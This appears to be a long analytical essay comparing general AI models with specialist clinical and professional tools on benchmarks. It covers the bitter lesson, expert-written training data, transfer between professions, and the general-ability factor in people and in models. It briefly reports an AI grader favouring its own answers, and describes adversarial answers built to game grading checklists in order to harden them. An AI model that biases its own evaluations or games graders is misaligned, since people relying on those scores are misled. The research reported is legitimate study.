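| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
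| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Access to clinical tools | By hand, through a browser | Through a programming interface |
| Layout of answers | Each system's own | The same for all |
| Result | General models ahead | OpenEvidence ahead |

### Reviewers, vendors and the NYU paper

The first version of the NYU paper, from December 2025, contained only the exam and HealthBench. One of the journal's reviewers objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers and that another OpenAI model had scored highest. The reviewer also objected that the general models might have seen both public tests in training, and that two clinical tools were too few to support the conclusion that specialisation doesn't help.

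Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the hospital questions and the physician ratings. They also replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies, dropped the statistics that treated each kind of system as a group, and limited their conclusion to "particular tasks". The panel was GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models the study was testing. The reviewer still thought this was circular ("We are being played by the tech companies"), and Vishwanath's team agreed that readers should treat the physicians' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

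OpenEvidence criticized the paper on similar grounds after publication. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes the company's complaint that one of its answers scored 20% lower on HealthBench because it lacked a particular email header. Daniel Nadler, the company's founder, told Palmer that rival models had the test questions and answers in their training data, and that his company had chosen not to train on them.

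Contamination of this kind is a good reason to discount the exam scores, but it can't explain the ratings of the hospital questions, which were never public. OpenEvidence's complaint is also awkward because, as Kucharski points out, the company had advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam a year earlier. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in September the company announced a score of 100% on MedQA, one of the two tests it had called flawed.

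The company also called for a retraction. According to Spichak, it alleged that the authors had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it declined. Some of the NYU authors had helped build a hospital model, Lang1. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that he and his coauthors had disclosed their interests as the journal required. They began collecting OpenEvidence's answers in September 2025 and submitted the paper that December, so its appearance in June is weak evidence about their motives.

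UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, objected more narrowly that the sample was small and nobody could reproduce it. This seems fair, because only sample questions were published, so outsiders can't check how typical the full set of 100 was. The company's own evaluation is no easier to check. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that UpToDate Expert AI achieved 99.9% "clinical alignment" on more than 15,000 criteria under a framework the company designed.

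### Does it matter where the questions came from?

Doctors use these products for different kinds of questions. Adam Rodman told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each study used questions that doctors had already judged suitable for one of the products. The NYU questions may have favoured GPT and similar models, while the other study's questions may have favoured OpenEvidence.

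Oermann has suggested that the length of the questions matters. He told Palmer that NYU's physicians tended to ask short questions, and Palmer adds that the questions in the other study were far longer. The published examples don't fit this very well. Feng and colleagues print a random sample of 20 questions from OpenEvidence, each a single sentence or phrase, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary nodule from a pulmonary mass?" Many are requests for a published fact, which a tool that searches the medical literature should be good at finding.

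Feng and colleagues also ran their comparison on 187 questions from OpenAI's HealthBench, which partly tests the home advantage. OpenEvidence's accuracy lead fell from 24.7 points to 14.1, and its leads on the other measures also shrank. The margins of error overlap, so the true drop in the accuracy lead could be small. OpenEvidence still led on all five measures.

A third group used questions from neither company. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built 100 cases from written requests for advice that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. For each case, specialists rated dozens of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. In the July 2026 version, four clinical tools made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. Doing nothing would have carried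 that risk in 37% of cases.

The source of the questions probably increased OpenEvidence's lead in Feng's study but doesn't seem to have created it. The NYU result seems to depend more on where its questions came from, because the only real questions in these studies on which physicians preferred the general models were ones that clinicians had chosen to ask a general model.

### Grading and access

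The two June studies reached opposite results even on HealthBench, although they used different samples of it. In the NYU study, AI models graded the answers against fixed criteria, and GPT-5.2 came first. In Feng's study, physicians judged the answers, and GPT-5.2's successor, GPT-5.5, had an accuracy win difference of −8 points on HealthBench questions. The origin of the questions can't explain that reversal, so the grading method or the system versions must have made a difference.

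The general models' wins are more likely to come from fixed grading criteria than from the use of AI graders alone. When Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, the models also generally picked OpenEvidence as the best, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. A grader with a checklist gives credit for each listed item, including an email header, while a physician comparing two answers can decide that the item doesn't matter.

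The physicians in the two studies also rated different qualities. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity in the NYU study, and its biggest lead in Feng's study was on source quality. Neither quality was rated separately in the other study. This can explain some of the difference in overall impressions, but not why OpenEvidence also won on accuracy and completeness in Feng's study.

Length had a large effect on some of those ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its completeness score rose from −41 points to 29, and its accuracy score rose from −23 to about 2. Physicians may have read short answers as less accurate, or GPT-5.5 may have left out facts that mattered. OpenEvidence had a positive score on every measure even when its answer was shorter.

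The way researchers collected answers may also have affected the scores. The clinical tools offered no programming interface to the NYU group, so the researchers typed in every question and copied out every answer, while software queried the general models directly. Copying can garble or cut off an answer, which is partly why Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's interface and displayed all answers in the same layout. Wu and colleagues tried both methods on about a tenth of their benchmark. In every comparison they could make, the product scored lower when tested by hand, though some of the manual tests took place a month or more earlier. Manual copying may account for part of OpenEvidence's poor clarity score at NYU.

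A reviewer asked the NYU group to match the length and format of the answers. The group refused, arguing that doctors have to use whatever layout a product has and that long-windedness is a real defect. I think that reasoning is fair for choosing a product to use on the ward, but leaving length and format unmatched makes the result a poor guide to how much each system knows about medicine.

### Versions

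On the exam and HealthBench, the NYU group also tested the clinical tools earlier than the general models. It collected the clinical tools' answers between September and November 2025 and the general models' answers in February 2026. It put the hospital questions to all the systems in February.

Both June studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a weaker Gemini is unlikely to explain why it outperformed OpenEvidence in the NYU study but did worse than OpenEvidence in Feng's. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but outsiders can't easily tell because the company doesn't publish version numbers.

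The cleanest experiment would have the same physicians judge the same versions of the tools on both sets of questions. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, so another group could run the experiment on their set now, but would need NYU's private questions to complete it.

### What the clinical tools do better

Another benchmark shows that the kind of task can change the ranking even within one study. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 items. It links each medical claim in its marking criteria to a passage in a guideline or similar source, so anyone can check why an answer lost points.

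On multiple-choice questions about guidelines, every system answered between 311 and 318 of 319 correctly. The systems did much worse when they had to apply that knowledge. On short cases that stated the question and supplied the relevant facts, they earned 29% to 66% of the points, and OpenEvidence came seventh with 36%. On real laboratory reports, where the systems had to identify the problem themselves, scores ranged from 18% to 45% and OpenEvidence came first. It also scored highest for clinical reasoning. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, led on the short cases and overall, and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol was best at recommending next steps.

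These scores partly measure familiarity with Chinese medicine, because the questions were in Chinese and many criteria required the system to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline. The prompts didn't ask for sources, so a system could interpret a case correctly and still lose points for not naming one. Zhao and colleagues also had to use OpenEvidence through its website. But the near-perfect guideline scores are consistent with the small differences in correctness at NYU. The leading systems seem to have most of the published knowledge (D in the formula above), and the larger differences come from how they use it.

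Part of how the tools perform depends on their instructions. More than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test or follow-up. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. Wu and colleagues think this is because the makers of clinical tools have already written careful instructions. If a developer can describe in a prompt what a busy physician expects from a consultation, a general model can use that knowledge too, even though it sounds tacit.

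The prompt narrowed the gap, but the clinical tools were still ahead of the best general models. The remaining difference might come from retrieval, training or a good base model, although Oermann warns that retrieval can fetch the wrong references. The researchers don't know which base models the companies use, so these studies can't show how much the specialisation itself adds.

For a hospital choosing a product, how well the product suits its doctors may matter more than any of these averages. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence partly because of its layout and references, but the NYU raters marked it down for clarity.

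### Patients

None of these studies measured whether patients did better. Physicians and AI graders judged written answers, usually to a single question, and nobody used those answers to treat a patient. Even the harm rates in the NOHARM study are estimates of what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly as written.

Doctors often don't follow the advice AI tools give them. Wu and colleagues also had 101 physicians write treatment plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations the model had given them, and their plans scored below those of leading models working alone. Kucharski describes a study of almost 1,500 patient visits at Kenyan clinics, where clinicians ignored just over 60% of an AI system's suggested edits to their notes. When they followed its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations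 than beneficial ones. A tool that gives better answers could therefore lead to worse results if doctors follow the wrong ones.

Although they agree on little else, Nadler and Oermann both told Palmer that they want large studies of patient outcomes. Nadler suggests comparing readmissions, medical errors and deaths across health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Those systems would also differ in many other ways, a problem that a randomised trial would avoid. But a trial can take years, and Jonathan Chen, one of the NOHARM researchers, points out that the technology changes faster than trials can be completed.

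## Does the bitter lesson explain why general models catch up?

The "bitter lesson" is the idea that simple methods with a lot of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. The phrase comes from a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). His argument explains why trained models replaced hand-written programs. Many people would also use it to explain this pattern, but it doesn't explain why one trained model beats another, which is what happened in most of the contests so far.

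### Sutton's argument

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research. Computation kept getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers mostly worked as if the amount they had would stay the same, which made building in human knowledge of the problem the obvious way to improve a program. Sutton writes that this always helped in the short term and was satisfying to do, but that progress later levelled off. The breakthrough eventually came from researchers who had scaled up search or learning.

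In chess, researchers tried to use human understanding of the game's structure, but the system that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did far more computation. Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes. Modern neural networks make only a few general assumptions about images and perform much better.

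The winning methods were general, but the programs built with them were specialized. The system that beat Kasparov only played chess. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point about MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind. Its developers used one general method, but they had to train a separate model for each game.

Sutton argued that learning beats hand-built knowledge. People often confuse this with the claim that broad training beats narrow training, which he did not make. A model trained only on medical records also learns from data, and such models improve as developers scale them up. Nothing in the essay implies that this model should perform worse than one also trained on case law and poetry.

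One could extend the argument to the breadth of training data. A single profession such as medicine produces much less text than the whole internet, so a developer with ten times more computation will soon run short of medical text and have to add other material. But this only helps if the other material makes the model better at medicine.

Wasi (2026), in *Position*, argues that broad training makes models worse at medicine, because conflicting tasks add noise. That could happen, but Wasi's formal argument assumes that specialist models perform better at their own tasks, which is the point in dispute. Wasi also compares the risk of a general model doing many tasks with the risk of a specialist model doing one. A hospital without the general model would need a specialist model for each task, and their risks would add up too.

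### Why the newer model might win

A general model that overtakes a specialist usually has a newer base and a developer that used more computation and spent more on data, engineers and testing. Skills from one field may also have carried over to another. The general model may write better too, as the low marks NYU physicians gave OpenEvidence for clarity suggest. Only the transfer of skills between fields comes from breadth itself. A company with enough money could build the other advantages into a medical model.

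Specialist training can also make up for a big difference in size. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, trained a small model on 1,000 expert-written tasks, mostly business writing and scheduling. On new tasks of the same kind, it came within half a point of an untrained model roughly 60 times larger. (They work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of data.)

The age of the base model is probably the most common confounder. John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor write in a *Financial Times* column, published in Arabic as *Do Smaller AI Models Threaten the Big Technology Companies?* (2026), that specialist models said to match frontier models had often matched the previous generation of them. Their example is a Kimi model that Fireworks AI fine-tuned on legal tasks. Anthropic had released a new Opus a few days before the results came out, and that model had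 already retaken the lead.

### The catch-up arithmetic

Suppose, for illustration, that specialist training adds 8 points to a model's score and that general models gain 6 points a year. A company trains the best general model, which scores 60, into a specialist that scores 68. If the company doesn't update the specialist, general models catch up in 8/6 of a year, or 16 months. If it repeats the training every year on the newest general model, its specialist stays ahead.

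| Months since launch | Best general model | Specialist, never rebuilt | Specialist, rebuilt every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 | 68 |
| 12 | 66 | 68 | 74 |
| 16 | 68 | 68 | 74 |
| 24 | 72 | 68 | 80 |
| 36 | 78 | 68 | 86 |

The rebuilt specialist's lead has shrunk from 8 points to 2 by the time of each update. Specialist training adds 8 points in both columns, so we can't judge whether it works from a general model's win over the neglected product.

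Many companies can't start from the best general model, because they need one whose weights they can download and train. If their base is a year behind, the specialist model starts only 2 points ahead and loses its lead after four months. Harvey's Tenet seems to have had this problem. Its legal training added about 9 points, but the best general model was 14 points ahead of Tenet's base on the October version of the test.

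Scores also rise more slowly near a ceiling. Suppose that specialist training removes a fifth of a model's errors and that a year of general progress removes 15% of them. For a model that scores 60 out of 100, these are the same gains of 8 and 6 points as before. For a model that scores 90, specialist training adds only 2 points and a year of general progress adds 1.5, so general models still take about 16 months to catch up with a neglected specialist.

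This complicates one of the tests suggested earlier, which checks whether the advantage of specialist training shrinks with each new base model. In this example the advantage shrinks from 8 points to 2, even though the training still removes the same share of errors. Researchers who run the test should report both the difference in points and the share of errors removed.

All of this assumes that the next general model will learn what the specialist knows, which it may not if the knowledge is private. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor describe an example from the investment firm Bridgewater. Its experts first wrote instructions for a model, but accuracy stayed just under 80%. Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines then trained an open Chinese model on how the firm's investors work through problems, and accuracy rose to 85%. The trained model made almost 30% fewer errors than frontier models,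 at about a fourteenth of the cost. The result was a month old when Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor wrote, so nobody could say how long the lead would last.

### Paid experts inside general models

The biggest problem with treating these contests as general against specialist is that the "general" models have had a lot of specialist training themselves.

*Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them* (2026), an article on the Chinese site ifeng, describes this work. A writer it calls Katya lost her job to ChatGPT and found work through Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. She joined several hundred people inventing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal, which took hours. Developers want these lists because software can check whether code runs but has no similar test for a good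 financial analysis. With a list of criteria, they can use reinforcement learning on such work too, as Harvey did with Tenet. According to the article, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write these criteria.

Mercor's figures give some idea of the scale. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier, and about 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large models that others build on. The revenue figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and the Chinese site Zhidongxi summarised in *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic*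 (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are customers, and Mercor has several competitors.

Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has a commercial interest in that claim, since Mercor sells such knowledge. But his customers, the AI developers, are the companies that know most about what general training can do, and they are buying more expert data every year. This is some evidence against the view that specialist training has become pointless. It doesn't prove that the data works, because the developers may be overpaying, and they use some of it only for testing.

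There is some direct evidence that expert input helps. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that, on health tasks, models learned more from grading criteria written with expert guidance than from purely machine-written ones. If this also holds for frontier models, a general model that wins at law may be winning partly because lawyers helped train it. The win would then partly support the specialised-expertise view, because general capability and published facts weren't enough. But it would also suggest that developers can buy much of the missing expertise.

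### Does training in one profession help in another?

Expert training would still count as general if lessons from one profession carried over to the rest. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model only on medical tasks, then gave it finance and law tasks that professionals had written.

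A stronger GPT model, not a doctor, wrote the training tasks and their grading criteria. It then tried to write answers that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. If a useless answer scored too well against an honest one, the system revised the criteria. Without that step, training barely improved the trained model's medical score.

With it, the model gained 14.2 points in medicine, 7.4 in finance, 5.6 in law and 11.0 in consulting, though the consulting test had only ten tasks. The tests use slightly different scoring rules, but the gains in finance and law were roughly half the gain in medicine, which is a lot for a model that hadn't been trained on tasks in either field.

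All the tests grade answers against long expert checklists, so the model may have learned to be specific and to cover what an expert would look for. That skill is more likely to have carried over than medical knowledge. In a smaller version of the model, almost all of the medical gain from the revised criteria came from writing tasks such as discharge summaries and referral letters. Consultation and research tasks gained half a point each. Knowing how to write a complete professional document is procedural knowledge, and much of it may be common to several professions.

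An earlier study, *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), found little transfer. It compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. On average, the trained models improved by 2.9 points in the fields they had trained on and got 3.2 points worse in others. Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither improved performance in law, medicine or finance.

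Hu and colleagues also report that a finance-trained model got worse at medicine and law. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study's two finance-trained models also got worse at finance and so had no gain to carry over to other fields. One of them scored 1.3% on a set of medical questions with three possible answers, and its base model scored 3.3%. Random guessing would have done far better, so the test probably measured whether the models gave their answers in the right format.

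Most of these models were also much smaller than the one Dai and colleagues used, and their training rewarded single correct answers rather than whole documents. The training in the newer study is closer to how frontier developers now train models for professional work, but this is one study of one base model.

Transfer between similar kinds of work is better established. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained a model on 1,000 simulated customer support tasks. The trained model passed 37% of new tasks of that kind, up from 25%, and improved by 4 to 7 points on three outside tests of software tool use. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks improved results on outside coding tests.

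### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. He told Patel in 2025 that they clearly use massive computation, but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. If he is right, today's general models are in the same position as the early chess programs, and paying lawyers to write grading criteria is the kind of short-term fix he warned about.

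Patel replied that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this was possible in principle but said that in practice researchers had always become locked into the approach based on human knowledge. The training that Dai and colleagues used partly addresses his objection, because their model improved by trial and error without expert-written examples. But its rewards still came from another language model's standard for a good answer, and Sutton wants systems to learn from what actually happens.

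Sutton was also sceptical about transfer: "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He meant that nothing in current training methods makes a model generalise well, and that a model does so only because researchers kept adjusting things until it worked. He could say the same about the results in finance and law. He added that nobody outside the developers knows what large models have already seen, so a right answer may not require any generalisation. This uncertainty applies to every comparison between a general model and a specialist.

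Sutton's other doubt is closer to the specialised-expertise view. He said that people become useful at work by learning about their own small part of the world, including what particular colleagues and clients like, and that the world is too big for anyone to teach a model all of that in advance. He also called his essay an observation about one period in history that need not hold for the next 70 years.

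### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could make four copies of one base model. They would leave the first unchanged and give the others equal amounts of further training, one in medicine, one in law and one in a mixture of unrelated fields. All four would then do unpublished medical and legal tasks with the same documents and software, and professionals would grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

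If the copy with mixed training did as well at medicine as the medical copy, the extra computation would explain the medical copy's gain. If the medical copy did best at medicine but no better at law than the untouched copy, it would have learned something specific to medicine. If it also did nearly as well at law as the legal copy, it would have learned something general. Repeating the experiment on a newer base model would show whether the value of specialist training fades.

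Researchers have run parts of this experiment. *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026) compares one model before and after training in the analysis of European property companies. The model's score on companies it had not trained on rose from 67% to 83%, with the largest gains on tasks that needed judgement. But the comparison used only 35 examples and did not include a copy of the model trained for the same amount on something else. Hu and colleagues gave three copies of a small model equal amounts of training, one on mathematics, one on coding and one on questions from other subjects, but they did not train separate copies for law and medicine.

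Even the full experiment would start from a base model already trained on broad text, so it could not test the effect of broad pre-training. To test that, a developer would have to train two models from scratch with the same amount of computation, one on medical text alone and one on a mixture that included the same medical text. The medical-only model would probably have to repeat its training data many times, because there isn't enough medical text for a frontier-sized training run.

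## Does one general ability drive performance across professions?

Dai and colleagues found that training a model in medicine can also improve its work in law and finance. We would expect this if a single general ability drove performance in all three fields. Psychologists have argued about such an ability in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply similar statistics to AI models' scores and usually find an even stronger pattern, though it may have a different cause.

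### Ability and job performance

General mental ability (GMA) is what is common to a person's scores on varied cognitive tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and spatial reasoning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Measures of GMA from sets of tests that psychologists built independently also agree almost perfectly.

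Researchers usually study whether general mental ability (GMA) matters at work by testing employees and asking supervisors to rate their job performance. The correlation between test scores and ratings is called the test's validity. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. If the validity is 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of the group) get ratings that average 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. Differences in scores then account for 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in ratings.

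*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. It estimated the validity of general mental ability tests for predicting job performance at 0.51, and for decades most personnel psychologists regarded ability as the best predictor. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues published much lower estimates. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two sets of estimates.

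| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| GMA test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Every applicant in a structured interview gets the same planned questions. In a work sample test, applicants do part of the job. The last column shows the validity each method should exceed in about 90% of settings.

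The top-ranked methods are all specific to a job. Sackett and colleagues also calculated how much validity an employer would lose by giving ability no weight in a combination of six predictors. Validity falls from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new estimates, compared with a fall from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older ones.

This is evidence against the view that ability alone makes a good professional, but weaker evidence against the general-capability view, which treats domain knowledge as equally important. A job knowledge test mostly measures domain knowledge, perhaps with some institutional knowledge, but it also partly measures ability. Cucina and Hayes, two of Sackett's critics, point out that an employer who selects on job knowledge is inadvertently selecting on ability too.

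Even the six predictors together leave more than 60% of the variation in performance unexplained. Tacit or institutional knowledge may explain some of the rest, but effort, luck and a good boss must explain some too.

### The dispute over range restriction

Much of the fall from 0.51 to 0.31 comes from a disagreement about the correction for range restriction, which occurs when the people studied differ less in ability than the people who applied. If a law firm hires only outstanding graduates, its lawyers differ little in ability, so other things largely decide who does best. The correlation between ability and performance is therefore lower inside the firm than it would be if the firm had hired everyone who applied.

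The usual correction takes the observed correlation, r, and the ratio U, which is the standard deviation of ability among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired:

corrected r = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

If the observed correlation is 0.25 and the standard deviation of ability is 1.5 times as large among applicants as among the people hired, the top of the fraction is 0.375. The bottom is √(1 − 0.0625 + 0.1406), or about 1.04, so the corrected correlation is about 0.36. The correction roughly doubles the share of variation that ability explains, from 6% to 13%.

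Researchers also correct for noise in supervisors' ratings by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.6, the figure Sackett's team used, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32. Adding the range correction raises it to 0.46 if U is 1.5, not far from the 1998 estimate, or to 0.34 if U is 1.06, close to the 2022 estimate.

Both values of U come from real data. John Hunter, Schmidt's co-author, used studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test used by the US Employment Service. He had no figures for applicants, so he pooled workers from many jobs instead, and their ability varied about 50% more than that of workers within a single job. Sackett, Berry and colleagues repeated the calculation on a newer set of about 38,000 people in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*. They also reduced the pooled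 spread by 10%, because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce. Their estimate of the applicants' spread was 6% larger than the workers'. When they made the same adjustment to another team's reanalysis of Hunter's studies, the difference was about 16%. An observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.26 with the 6% figure and 0.29 with the 16% figure.

More generally, Sackett argues that psychologists measured range restriction in one kind of study and applied the correction to another. The correction factors mostly came from studies in which applicants took the test before the employer chose among them. But about 80% of the studies being corrected tested people who already had the job, and employers had almost never used that test to hire them. Hiring by interview, for example, narrows the range of ability among employees only slightly, unless interview scores correlate very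 strongly with ability and the employer hires few of the applicants.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, replies that employers can select for ability without a test. They look at education and hold interviews, both of which reflect ability, and people tend to choose jobs that suit their ability. Other critics argued that studies of applicants and studies of current employees find similar correlations. Sackett and colleagues answer with a 1984 review in which the average correlation was 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 when the employer tested people but ignored the scores, and 0.26 when the employer used the test to hire. This is roughly the pattern their argument predicts.

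*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) estimates the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at only 0.22 in studies from this century. An earlier version of the analysis, with 113 studies, suggested that the correlation is low because there are now fewer manufacturing jobs and supervisors care more about teamwork. Several of Sackett's critics, including Kulikowski and Cucina, then jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (2025).

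Sackett's team seems to be right that 1.5 is too high for most of these studies. But their estimates are for employers choosing among applicants. How much ability matters for being a doctor is a wider question, because it also concerns people who could never have got into medical school. U is larger for this wider group than for any hospital's applicants, though nobody has measured it. The formula also assumes that the relationship between ability and performance follows the same straight line for people who have never done the job.

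Ability may matter more in professional work than 0.22 or 0.31 implies, for two other reasons. Kulikowski objects that the 2022 estimate mixes simple jobs with complex ones, where ability has a greater effect, and professions are among the most complex jobs. The ratings also cover much more than skill at a task. Sackett and colleagues distinguish people's typical performance over months, which depends partly on effort, from the best they can do while someone is watching, which the team expects ability to predict better. US Army research in the 1980s tested the second kind by having soldiers do set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while an observer ticked off each step. AI benchmarks work much more like these tests than like ratings.

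### How ability helps

The main explanation for the link between ability and performance is that able people learn a job faster and end up knowing more about it. Hunter and Schmidt developed this idea in the 1980s. Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge tested it in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (1986), using data from four studies with 1,474 people in total. They used path analysis, in which researchers assume which variables affect which others and estimate the strength of each effect from the correlations.

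A coefficient on an arrow is the number of standard deviations by which the effect changes when the cause rises by one standard deviation and the other causes stay the same. To get the total effect of ability, we multiply the coefficients along each route and add the routes together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the coefficients are:

- ability to job knowledge: 0.5
- job knowledge to performance: 0.6
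- ability directly to performance: 0.1

Ability's effect through knowledge is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and its direct effect is 0.1, so its total effect is 0.4, three-quarters of which comes from knowing more. Between two people with equal knowledge, one standard deviation of ability makes a difference of only 0.1 in performance.

Schmidt and colleagues found that ability and experience both improved performance on work samples mainly by increasing job knowledge. Ree, Carretta and Teachout, in *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents*, applied a similar model to 3,428 officers on a 53-week pilot course, with classroom grades as the measure of knowledge and check flights as the work sample. Ability again affected flying through what the officers had learned. The pilots are closer to professionals than most workers in this literature, although check flights during training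 are very different from performance over a career. In both studies the researchers assumed which variables affected which, and path analysis can't prove those assumptions correct.

The model has an odd implication for AI. A language model has already absorbed much of a profession's published knowledge, so general capability can add little more through learning. If its direct effect on performance is also small, systems with the same knowledge should perform about equally well, even if they differ greatly in general capability.

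The medical results don't fit that prediction. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, ten systems scored nearly perfectly on questions about guidelines but differed widely on short cases. Either general capability has a larger direct effect on performance in AI systems than in people, or knowledge test scores mean something different for AI systems.

The second explanation seems at least partly right. A soldier who can answer detailed questions about radios has probably repaired a few, so a test of the facts also roughly measures procedural skill. A language model can learn the same answers from a manual without repairing a radio. The strong effect of job knowledge in people may therefore include the effect of tacit and procedural skill, and we can't assume that a system with the facts also has that skill.

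### One dimension in benchmark scores

AI researchers look for general ability in a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that explains the most variation between models, called the first component. The second component explains the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If every benchmark measured the same thing, the first component would explain all the variation. With 12 unrelated benchmarks and many models, it would explain little more than a twelfth.

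The result depends mostly on how strongly the benchmarks correlate with one another. If K benchmarks all correlate at r, the first component's share is:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Zhu's 12 benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79, which implies that the first component should explain about (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 81%, of the variance. It actually explained 79.4%. A large first component therefore shows little more than that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

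Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis but excludes the variation unique to each benchmark. A factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common is not comparable with a component's share of all the variation, although people often quote the two side by side.

The early studies disagreed about how many dimensions language model ability has. Burnell and colleagues' *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found one strong general factor and a weaker one. Ruan and colleagues' *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found a first component that was a weighted average of all the benchmarks and a second that emphasised mathematics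 and coding.

A single dominant dimension appears in most of the newer studies, including Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found a weaker one in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* and named the second component "Claudiness".

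| Study | Scores analysed | Share of the first dimension | What else appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% | Two more factors, with 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 66% | A weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing |
| Ruan and colleagues | Publicly accessible models | Nearly 80% | Small components for reasoning and programming |
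| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half | A borderline second component |
| Kearns | A leaderboard of open models | 72% of shared variation | The factor tracks model size |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | No second factor |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | A second component with 7% |
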